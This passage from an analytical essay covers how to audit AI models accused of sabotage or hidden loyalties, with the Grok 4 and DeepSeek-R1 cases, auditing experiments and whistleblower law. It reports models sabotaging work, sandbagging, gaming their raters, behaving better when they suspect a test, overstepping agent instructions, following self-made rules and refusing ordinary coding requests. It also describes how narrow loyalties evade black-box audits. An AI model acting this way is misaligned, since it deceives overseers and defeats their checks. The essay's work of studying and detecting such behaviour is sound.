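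1. An independent group collects 200 AI research tasks and 200 ordinary programming tasks from real projects, including some that involve race or other sensitive traits. Claude, Astra and Neon each do all of them, with the same written instructions.
2. The group removes names, dates and comments from the code and standardises its layout. Afterwards it asks the auditors to guess who wrote each sample. If they do no better than chance, the authorship was well hidden.
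3. Programmers prepare 200 extra samples. They plant a known fault in 100 of them, such as a line that drops some of the training data, and check the other 100 line by line to make sure they are clean.
4. Several models and some people audit the samples. Half of the audits use neutral instructions: "List any departure from the specification, with the file and line, or say that there are none." The other half use leading ones: "Find the subtle sabotage by Claude."
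5. Reviewers who don't know the author or the auditor's instructions check every departure that an auditor reports.
6. The group publishes the instructions, the code, the full traces (records of each model's messages and actions) and all the verdicts, including those that found nothing.

The extra samples measure the auditors. Suppose the results were these:

| Instructions | Planted faults found | Clean samples flagged | Likelihood ratio |
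|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 8 |
| Leading | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.5 |

The leading instructions find 10 more real faults but produce 50 more false positives. If 10% of ordinary samples contain a serious departure, then by Bayes' rule a sample flagged under neutral instructions has a 47% chance of containing one, compared with 14% under leading instructions. A developer who wants to catch everything might still use the leading version, as long as someone checks each finding before posting it.

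The main comparison is between the models. Suppose reviewers confirm serious departures in 20 of the 200 AI research tasks that Neon did and in 40 of the 200 that Claude did. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. With 20 tasks each, the same rates would give 2 and 4, a gap that chance could easily produce. A single project, like Astropulse's, is even weaker evidence.

The gap would also need an explanation, and each of the six predicts a different pattern.

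| Explanation | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Trained sabotage | Claude does much worse on AI research but not on equally hard ordinary tasks. Its faults pass the tests, its summaries misdescribe them, and they persist when a reviewer runs the model without any extra safeguards |
| Undisclosed limits | Claude's answers get worse, with no notice, when a request reveals that it concerns AI research. They recover when a reviewer runs the same model without extra safeguards |
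| Disclosed limits | Fable 5.2 is about as good as Opus 5.5 at kernels and similar work, however the user words the request. It follows instructions and reports its results honestly |
| Self-made rules | Departures cluster in long tasks, the traces contain a rule that nobody asked for, and deleting the rule stops them |
| Ordinary error | All the models make similar departures at similar rates, on every kind of task |
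| A led auditor | Leading instructions produce many more findings, including in clean samples and other models' code, and reviewers reject most of them |

Several of these could be true at once, and the Keeper case probably combines at least two. Outsiders would need Anthropic's help to tell trained sabotage from undisclosed limits, because they can't run Claude without whatever the company adds when serving it. The company could let a reviewer do so on its premises.

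The tasks have to be long, since short ones might never give Claude the chance to make a rule and become attached to it. They also have to look real. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicions of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would make the results too favourable. The group should therefore use ordinary customer accounts, which would also prevent Anthropic from treating the testers differently.

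Even clear evidence that Claude had sabotaged work wouldn't show that anyone at Anthropic had ordered it. Establishing that would require the company's training records and internal messages. The quickest way to check the existing complaints is to find out whether any safeguard acted on the sessions involved. Anthropic's records should show this once users supply their session IDs, and an outside reviewer could confirm what those records contain.

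Users can protect themselves before anyone runs such a test. *Overeager Coding Agents* reports that Claude Code never exceeded its instructions when they included a sentence requiring the user's consent, but did so in 17.1% of runs without that sentence. A company can add a similar sentence, require a person to approve any change that deletes customers' data, and regularly read the rules its agents have written for themselves. Keeper has already published enough evidence to justify all three measures, and it says it is restoring its members' preferences.

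## Testing a model for hidden loyalty

Faults in a model's work, like those that Claude's accusers reported, are evidence of a hidden loyalty only if they benefit a particular party. An investigator has to show that the model consistently gives one principal an advantage, that ordinary bias doesn't explain the advantage, and that nobody disclosed it. The accuser may also claim that someone put the loyalty there on purpose, but no test of the model can settle that, because it is a claim about people.

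Definitions of secret loyalty differ on whether someone must have caused it intentionally. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* includes this requirement, while *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* does not. The definition without intent is the better starting point for an inquiry, because outsiders can observe what a model does but can rarely find out how someone trained it.

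### Separating loyalty from luck and ordinary bias

An investigator can look for a consistent advantage by giving the model pairs of tasks that differ only in the name of the party who stands to gain. Suppose someone reports that a purchasing assistant secretly favours a supplier called Alder. The investigator writes 200 purchasing tasks and runs each one twice, once with an offer from Alder and once with the same offer from a comparable rival. If the model accepts 60% of Alder's offers and 50% of the rival's, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model with no preference would show a gap that large only about one time in 20.

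If the report doesn't name Alder, the investigator has to test many names, and some will look suspicious by chance. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, such as senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if every insider with access to training systems counts. Investigators can list these candidates and test each one, which the post treats as good news. However, a test that wrongly flags one name in 20 has a 72% chance of flagging at least one of 25 innocent names, and it would flag about 100 of 2,000. The investigator should therefore retest the flagged names on new tasks. Of 100 innocent names flagged once, about five would be flagged again by chance, and probably none would be flagged a third time.

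Ordinary bias recurs in every test, so retesting doesn't remove it. Models learn from text that praises some companies and countries more than others, and some models favour their own makers. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured this favouritism using news stories about AI companies' controversies. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 means wholly favourable to the model's own maker and wholly unfavourable to other companies, and −1 means the reverse.

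The bias can also be absent or reversed. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely it was that large language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035, and varied the company name attached to the post they were judging. Two GPT models gave the same estimate whether or not the company was OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9% lower when the company was Google. There is no single normal level of bias to subtract, so the investigator should give the same tasks to several companies' models. If they all favour Alder, Alder probably just has a good reputation.

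A model may also favour a company because someone has told it that the company made it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers added one line telling a model that it was a competitor's product, the model preferred the competitor. The same happened with an invented model from an invented company. This suggests an easy check for a model that seems loyal to its maker: telling it that another company made it. If the preference moves to the new company, a planted loyalty to the original maker becomes less likely.

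The investigator then checks whether anyone disclosed the preference. A shop's AI assistant that recommends the shop's own products has no hidden loyalty if the shop tells customers that it favors them. Disclosure can be partial. For example, Anthropic described its June limits on Claude in a document but didn't reveal them to the affected users.

Evidence that someone planted a loyalty has to come from the developer's records, which may show who added particular training examples, who approved them, and which saved version of the model first showed the behaviour. Comparing weights, as HonestAGI did with Pangu, can help establish whether one model was derived from another, but not whom a model favours.

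### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a new model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Gizmodo's *Researchers Find Grok 4 Checking Elon Musk's Opinions Before Answering Sensitive Questions* reports that a caption read "Considering Elon Musk's views", and that Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages before answering "Israel". MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that 54 of those 64 sources concerned Musk.

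The programmer Simon Willison paid for his own account and reproduced the result on his first attempt. The model's log showed that it had searched X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas (Willison 2025, *Grok*). TechCrunch found the same behaviour on other topics, and The Decoder lists abortion, the First Amendment and immigration among those that triggered it. Howard said that less sensitive questions didn't trigger it.

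This is very good evidence that the searches happened, because they appeared in Grok's log and several people reproduced them from separate accounts. But Grok didn't always search for Musk's statements. Willison found a user who had asked the same question and got "Palestine" after Grok searched for its own earlier statements. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, he got a long comparison of both sides' arguments.

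Grok's search for Musk's views also doesn't show that Musk gained an advantage. To show that, a tester would have to ask Grok many questions repeatedly, with and without access to Musk's posts, and measure whether access moved the answers towards his position. A single answer of "Israel" isn't enough, because Grok might have given it without the search.

Willison doubted that anyone had told Grok to look for Musk's opinion. He asked Grok for its system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI gives the model. The text it returned included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides and didn't mention Musk. He guessed that Grok looked for Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. A model can repeat its instructions incompletely, but the effect of rewording the question supports his guess.

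xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). It said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so as to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

The behaviour was probably an accident. That explanation fits the experiments in which models took the side of whichever company they were told had made them, and anyone planting a secret loyalty would hardly want customers to see the searches on screen. But the company had an obvious interest in calling it an accident, and the fix doesn't settle the matter, because the new instruction could have stopped the searches whether or not anyone had intended them.

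### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive customers

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes a larger and more systematic test. CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. One description was blank, and none was relevant to the code required. CrowdStrike sent every combination to each model five times, for a total of 30,250 responses per model.

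Another AI model then rated the security of each response from 1 to 5. A person rated 85 responses in the same way, and on these the AI judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. CrowdStrike ran R1's published weights directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could have affected the results.

When the prompt didn't describe the customer, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which readers could easily misunderstand. The rate rose by 8.2 percentage points, a relative increase of 43%, and nearly three-quarters of the programs for the Tibetan customer had no serious flaw.

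Chance could explain that one comparison. There were 250 responses to each description, so the gap is 68 flawed programs against about 48. If the responses were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. CrowdStrike had 120 descriptions to compare with the blank one, so three or four such gaps would be unsurprising.

The pattern across descriptions is better evidence. CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. But six of the eight political phrases it tried concerned subjects sensitive to Beijing, so most differences that arose by chance would have involved those subjects too. A fairer comparison would include places and groups that are equally unusual in coding requests but of no interest to China, such as Bhutan or a movement banned somewhere else.

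The refusals can't plausibly be due to chance. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost never refused. Sometimes R1 wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, then replied that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike concluded that the behaviour must be in the weights.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur group. R1 repeatedly produced sites with severe flaws, including one that let anyone open the administrator's pages. CrowdStrike says a football fan club's site had much milder faults but gives no comparable figures for the fan club, so the size of the difference is unclear.

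CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things in general, which then affected its code. A more ordinary possibility is that R1 learned from text in which small or persecuted groups tend to have amateur websites. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

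Neither explanation involves a hidden loyalty to the Chinese state, and the insecure code isn't good evidence of one. Any hacker could exploit the flaws, and Chinese agencies would first have to know which Tibetan companies had used R1. The refusals serve the government's known policy much more directly and are less hidden, because the rules are public and a customer can see that R1 has refused. Whatever the explanation, a company that uses R1 should check R1's code for security flaws, since almost a fifth of it was vulnerable even when the prompt mentioned no political subject.

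### What auditing experiments have found

Howard and CrowdStrike each looked for one suspected pattern, but a model audit often has to start without knowing what to look for. To test how well such audits work, researchers build models with a deliberate problem and ask people who haven't been told what it is to find it.

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. Their model's hidden objective was to give responses that it predicted would score highly under the system used to rate it in training, even when that system was wrong. Four teams had up to three days to investigate the model. Three could examine its weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages, as an ordinary customer would. Only the three teams with access to the weights and data found the objective.

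This is a strong hint that access matters, but only one team lacked it, and that team might have failed anyway. The result also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data helped more. The objective served no principal, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about finding loyalties.

AI models can now do much of the searching. In 2025, an agent described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent tested succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. Its average success rate across tools ranged from 22% to 51%, depending on how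 the researchers had trained the models. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so current agents may well do better.

The agent could make 10 guesses and needed only one to be right, which raised those success rates. Every model also had something to find, so the rates don't show how often the agent would accuse a clean one. One tool, meant to make models more honest by adjusting their internal activity, encouraged false accusations because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3% with that tool.

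Other experiments included a few clean models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, asked auditors to find models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, hid three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work among five. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the results of Microsoft's test of a scanner for backdoors that produce a fixed output.

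| Experiment | Bad models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |

After 160 hours of work, Taylor's auditors flagged every clean model and only half of the bad ones, so a flag from them was worthless as evidence. They did slightly better in a second phase, when they could also train the models, but still classified only two of the five correctly. The people who built the clean models had deliberately given them odd habits, so ordinary models would probably cause fewer false positives. But ordinary models have odd habits too, and an investigator looking for disloyalty can easily mistake one for a sign of it.

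Treutlein and colleagues' auditor identified all five models correctly in under two hours. He knew he was looking for saboteurs, and nobody had trained the models to hide what they were doing. He also read individual conversations himself. The automated agent, working alone, found only one of the three saboteurs because its summaries averaged thousands of conversations and left out the few incriminating ones.

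The scanner's record looks best, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. If the true rate were 20%, a test of 13 clean models would still produce no false positives about 5% of the time. The scanner also searches mainly for fixed triggers, so it is poorly suited to finding a model that favours its principal in varied ways. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* examined loyalties themselves and found that black-box audits often miss narrow ones.

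### How much a clean audit should reassure

Suppose a government department receives 1,000 reports over the years that a model it uses has a hidden loyalty, and 100 of them are true. This 10% is probably too high, since neither the Grok case nor the R1 case established a planted loyalty. The department can choose between three kinds of audit, whose detection and false positive rates are also hypothetical.

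| Audit | Loyal models flagged | Clean models flagged | Chance of loyalty after a flag | Chance of loyalty after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From outside, no principal named | 30% | 10% | 25% | 8.0% |
| From outside, principal named | 50% | 10% | 36% | 5.8% |
| Principal named, with training data and records | 85% | 5% | 65% | 1.7% |

In the first row, the audit flags 30 of the 100 loyal models and 90 of the 900 clean ones, so 30 of the 120 flagged models (25%) are loyal. It passes the other 70 loyal models and 810 clean ones, so 70 of the 880 models that pass (8%) are loyal. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of a hidden loyalty only from 10% to 8%. A supplier who presents such a result as proof that its model has no hidden loyalty is greatly overstating the evidence.

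The third audit is much more informative, but 15 of the 870 models it passes still have a hidden loyalty, and about a third of the models it flags don't. A flag is therefore enough reason to take a model off sensitive work while someone examines the evidence behind it, but not enough to accuse the developer of planting a loyalty.

Repeating the first audit would be of limited help, because a repeat can miss a loyalty for the same reason the first audit did. If three audits missed loyalties independently, three clean results would lower the probability of a hidden loyalty to about 5%. If they missed a loyalty because their questions didn't cover the right subject, the probability would stay close to 8%. The department would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as the training data.

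The gap between the first two rows shows how much it helps an auditor to know the principal's name. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that detection improved when auditors knew the principal, though it remained low overall. It also found that checks of the training data could identify planted examples, which is why the third row assumes much more success. An outside auditor usually can't check the training data, so a supplier's willingness to allow it matters almost as much as the auditor's skill.

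Results also depend on the test's setup. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used one AI model to audit another for several kinds of bad behaviour, including cheating on impossible coding tasks, and scored the behaviour from 1 to 10. They also tested the same audited models with extra material given to the auditor. In one pairing, the average cheating score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor had records of the audited model's performance on a related test. In another, it fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditor had some real code to make its scenarios more realistic.

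A short description of the related test, without any records, produced most of the increase. This suggests that auditors benefit from knowing more clearly what to look for, though the effect disappeared when Slater and colleagues framed the same behaviour differently. They found no consistent effect on the other two behaviours they studied. A single clean score therefore means little unless the auditor reports the setup and tries several other setups.

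An audit covers only the system the auditor tested. A test of Grok 4 without its search tool would have missed the searches for Musk's views, and CrowdStrike's test of R1's weights couldn't detect anything DeepSeek adds in its app. A developer can also change a model's instructions the day after the audit. xAI changed Grok's within a week of the first complaints. The department should ask which version the auditor tested, with which tools and instructions, and compare that setup with the one its own staff use.

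A report of a suspected loyalty is most useful to an auditor when it names the suspected principal and the model version, and includes the exact prompts, the full answers and the number of times the reporter tried each prompt, including the times when nothing odd happened. An auditor can do little with the claim that "the model is biased towards China", but can quickly repeat a test in which the model rejected a Taiwanese supplier's offer in 14 of 20 attempts and accepted the identical offer from a mainland Chinese supplier in 15 of 20.

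## What regulators and police can do with a report

An AI developer can check its own logs and audit its own models, but it can't search an employee's home or make another company hand over records. The report may also accuse the developer itself. Police and regulators have wider powers, though each can act only on certain kinds of report.

Suppose an engineer at a large Californian AI developer suspects that a colleague is working for a foreign state. What officials can do depends on what information she can give them beyond her suspicion.

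### From a tip to a full investigation

If she contacts the FBI, her tip goes to a national centre that vets it and can pass it to a local field office. *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes the next steps. Agents may search public and government records and call her back to clarify what she meant. A supervisor then closes the matter or opens an assessment, the lowest of three levels of inquiry.

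An assessment needs an authorised purpose, such as preventing espionage, and a clear objective. It doesn't need any particular factual basis, but the FBI's manual forbids assessments based on groundless speculation, or solely on someone's national origin, ethnicity or religion. In one of the manual's examples, a marina owner reports that five Middle Eastern men rented a boat and asked for charts. That isn't enough to justify an assessment, but one may be appropriate if the men also asked him to circle the military bases and nuclear power plants. Similarly, the FBI would need more from the engineer than that her colleague is Chinese and stays late, such as a report that he has asked her for the password to the server that holds the model weights.

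The Department of Justice's guidelines for the FBI, which date from 2008, set out what each level requires and allows.

| Level | Factual basis | What agents can do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | None in particular | Search records, interview people, use informants, watch someone in public, subpoena the subscriber details of a phone or email account | None, but a supervisor reviews most of them every 30 days |
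| Preliminary investigation | Any information or allegation that indicates a possible federal crime or threat to national security | Nearly all lawful methods, including undercover operations and polygraphs, but not wiretaps or physical searches under a warrant | Six months; the field office can add six more, and headquarters can extend it further |
| Full investigation | Specific facts that reasonably indicate such a crime or threat | All lawful methods, with a court's approval where the law requires it | None |

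If the colleague told the engineer that he wanted the password for a friend at a consulate, her word alone could support a preliminary investigation, the second level. The third level would probably require more evidence, such as a log showing that he had copied the weights. Even then, agents must persuade a judge that they have probable cause before searching his home.

The guidelines also let the FBI investigate to protect an organisation that may be a target of infiltration, even if it suspects no one in particular. Agents could reasonably treat Coxon's claim about Chinese spies as a reason to ask OpenAI and Anthropic what they have seen.

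The FBI opened and closed about 127,000 assessments from 2018 to 2024. About 124,000 were of the type that usually follows a tip or lead, and roughly 14% of those became investigations. The FBI closed 63% of the others within 60 days. The 14% is a poor guide to the share of tips about spies that are true, because it covers every kind of federal crime, it leaves out tips that never became assessments, and an investigation may clear its subject.

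A closed FBI assessment doesn't prove innocence. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general reported weaknesses in how the FBI had assessed some people who later carried out terrorist attacks. No one knows how often agents open assessments they shouldn't. GAO found that the FBI relies on staff to report their own rule violations, which the FBI itself thinks produces an undercount.

### What Californian law protects

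The engineer may worry more about her job than about the FBI's procedures. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for employees of the leading AI companies. The section bars employers from punishing an employee for reporting a breach of any law or regulation to the government, or to someone inside the company with authority to deal with it. She needs reasonable cause to believe someone broke the law, so the section can protect her even if she is wrong.

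It also covers reports about colleagues, because a California appeals court held in *McVeigh v. Recology* (2013) that the lawbreaker doesn't have to be the employer. The engineer therefore has good protection if she reports that a colleague stole trade secrets. But it isn't a crime to be secretly committed to a foreign government, so she may have no protection if that is all she reports about him.

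Confidentiality agreements complicate reporting. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. Neither this immunity nor section 1102.5 covers ordinary conversations with an outside safety group, like those that preceded OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers.

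SB 53, a Californian law on the most advanced AI models, covers some dangers even when no other law has been broken. Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* states that the law's protections for workers took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague whose job includes investigating such problems. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk".

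The Act defines that risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The Act covers few employees, only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. An engineer who trains models may not be covered either. But section 1102.5 should protect her if she reports that her employer has broken SB 53, because that is a breach of state law.

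Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report these dangers internally. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must update the reporter every month and give its officers and directors a summary every quarter, except for any officer or director accused in the report. These rules are useful because regular updates make a report harder to neglect. But the reporter may still be identified if only a few people could have known the details, and the channel is little help if the suspect works on the team that reads the reports.

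SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could steal a company's best model, and the company could have no duty under this provision to tell California. The Act also requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, and to do what they have published. The engineer may therefore have a stronger case under SB 53 if she reports that the company skipped its own security checks than if she reports the theft.

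### The European channel and the stalled federal bill

The European Union's AI Office opened an online whistleblower channel in November 2025. It accepts reports of suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act from people with a professional connection to a model's provider, in any official EU language. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous and still receive questions and updates through an encrypted inbox. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most capable ones must protect them against theft and report serious incidents, so the channel would cover a report that a company had neglected either duty.

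Since 2 August 2026, EU law has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act, but someone employed in California may not be able to rely on it.

In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill the largest gap. It would cover reports of security weaknesses that could let foreign states steal model weights or algorithmic secrets, even if nobody had broken a law (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025). Employers couldn't use a contract to remove the protection. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back and double her lost pay, according to Legisletter's guide to the bill, *S. 1792*. Disclosures to the press would probably remain unprotected.

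The bill has supporters in both parties, and *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the responsible Senate committee in favour of it. But nobody can rely on it yet. When Legisletter updated its guide in June 2026, the bill had not advanced since 15 May 2025, when it was introduced and referred to that committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

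### Reports that none of these laws fit

The table shows what the engineer could expect from the laws in force, depending on what she reports.

| Report | FBI | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague secretly supports a foreign state but has done nothing unlawful | At most an assessment, and only if there is more to it than his background or opinions | No protection | No protection | Outside its remit |
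| A colleague copied model weights for an outsider | Can investigate | Protects her | Doesn't protect her unless the company also broke the Act or created a catastrophic risk | Can act if the company failed to guard the model or hid a serious incident |
| The company ignores its published rules for guarding weights | Usually no federal crime to investigate | Protects her | Protects her if she is a covered employee | Can act if the AI Act's security duties apply to the model |
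| A model secretly favours someone | Can investigate if this is part of a crime, such as fraud | Protects her only if she reasonably believes it breaks a law | Protects her only if there is a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act | Can act only if it breaches the AI Act |

These laws cover hidden loyalties least well, because none of them forbids a hidden loyalty as such. A purchasing assistant that quietly steers contracts to a favoured supplier falls far below SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The Act's definition of a critical safety incident also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. That could apply to a loyalty planted by a rogue employee, but not to one planted by the company, which would already know about it.

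She would do better to look for a false statement by the company. If it has told customers that the model is impartial, a hidden loyalty might break consumer protection law, and section 1102.5 would then apply.

### What happened to Peiter Zatko's report about Twitter

Peiter Zatko's report about Twitter (now X) combined claims about spies with claims that regulators could pursue more easily. Zatko, a well-known hacker, ran the company's security from November 2020 until it dismissed him in January 2022. That July he sent disclosures to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers; and the Justice Department. Congressional committees also received copies, and The Washington Post and CNN made the story public in August.

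Zatko alleged that about half of Twitter's employees had access to its live systems and users' data, and that the company kept too few logs to know what they did with it. He also alleged that India's government had forced Twitter to hire at least one of its agents. In September he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that, shortly before his dismissal, he had learned from colleagues that the FBI had warned Twitter about at least one Chinese intelligence agent on its payroll.

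Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, called Zatko's account a "false narrative" and said the company had dismissed him for poor leadership and performance. According to press reports, Twitter's representatives denied the Indian allegation before a parliamentary committee in Delhi.

In August 2022, two weeks before the disclosures became public, a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia while he was a manager at Twitter. A federal appeals court later upheld the conviction. Prosecutors also charged an engineer, Ali Alzabarah, with looking up users' private data for the Saudis, but he left the country and has not stood trial. Both cases concern events in 2014 and 2015, long before Zatko joined. They justify a higher base rate for foreign agents at Twitter, but they aren't evidence of an Indian or a Chinese agent.

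His claims about access also gained some support when a second former employee told Congress and the FTC that engineers could still post from any user's account.

The allegations that India and China had agents at Twitter were never publicly resolved. Prosecutors don't appear to have charged anyone over either allegation, and the FBI doesn't appear to have publicly confirmed its warning. Zatko's account of the warning was at best second-hand, but an official with the right clearance could have checked it simply by asking the FBI. The public doesn't know whether anyone asked or what the FBI answered.

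The agencies could pursue the rest of the report because Zatko had tied it to rules they enforce. Twitter was a public company, so the SEC could act on misleading statements about its security. A 2011 FTC order required the company to protect users' data. Both agencies can demand documents about who had access to what, though neither looks for spies.

The engineer at the AI developer could similarly report to the SEC that her company's statements to investors about its security are false. The SEC accepts such tips about private companies too, and its rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it.

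### What 30 whistleblower cases can and can't show

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) studies what happens to people who report wrongdoing. Its 30 cases were drawn at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each one, Beri and Baker recorded 58 details from interviews and news reports.

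Of the 30 whistleblowers, 17 clearly suffered retaliation and another three may have (57–67%). Employers unjustly dismissed 20–30% of the whistleblowers, and at least four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43–57% but helped those of 17–30%. Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it.

The 17 cases of retaliation among 30 whistleblowers don't establish that the engineer's own risk is about 60%. Beri and Baker acknowledge that the lists favour famous cases, and a dismissal or a death threat helps to make a case famous. Cases in which a manager quietly fixes the problem and thanks the employee rarely appear on Wikipedia. The sample is also small. Even if the 30 were a random sample of all whistleblowers, 17 cases of retaliation would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to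 73%.

The study is even less useful for judging whether a report is true, because it includes only people whose reports succeeded. Although 87% of them had moral motives, this doesn't show that a sincere colleague is probably right, since the lists leave out people who were sincere but wrong.

Beri and Baker make ten proposals for a government office that would handle reports about AI companies. They want the office to pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty, and they want lawmakers to set penalties high enough to deter lawbreaking. They would ban retaliation and offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence. They say the office should accept anonymous tips, protect its computers against hackers and have enough staff to read what it receives. It should also publicise itself, earn the trust of potential whistleblowers and advise those who are unsure whether they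 have seen a violation.

The case for more staff is strong. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year, and critics say that only 30 to 50 people review them, which would be two or three tips per person every working day.

Rewards would do less for the kinds of report that concern the engineer. SB 53's maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, which is less than many AI researchers earn in a year. If a spy has stolen from the company, there may be no penalty to share. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little damage as long as they rarely lead to a penalty. That is reasonable when the accused is a large company, but a named employee can lose his reputation and access to his own work well before anyone clears him.

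### Holding a report until another matches it

Many people who notice something odd don't want to be the only accuser. In *Information Escrows* (2012), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed letting a witness give a sealed report to an intermediary, who passes it on only if somebody else reports the same person. Callisto, a US nonprofit, has used this method for reports of sexual assault on college campuses.

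An escrow also produces better evidence. Each witness writes her account before she knows of any other, so the second report is much less likely to be based on the first.

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom have a hidden allegiance. Two colleagues know each employee well enough to notice something. As in the first section's illustration, each colleague has a 40% chance of reporting an employee who has a hidden allegiance and a 2% chance of reporting one who doesn't. If the colleagues judge independently, the average results are as follows.

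| Reports about a person | With a hidden allegiance | Without one | Chance that such a person has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, so the escrow releases them | 0.8 | 2 | 29% |
| One, so the escrow holds it | 2.4 | 196 | 1.2% |
| None | 1.8 | 4,797 | 0.04% |

The escrow has the considerable benefit of keeping the names of 196 innocent people from their employer. But it also withholds reports about 2.4 of the five people with a hidden allegiance, three times as many as it exposes. Even when reports match, they justify only an inquiry.

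A report held in escrow until a second witness comes forward may be released too late to act on. If the engineer has seen her colleague copying weights, a second witness might not come forward until a year later, when the weights are gone and the company has deleted its logs. An escrow therefore suits a vague worry about someone's loyalties better than a theft in progress. The intermediary can reduce the risk by letting the witness set a release date, or by advising the company, without saying why, to keep its storage logs for longer.

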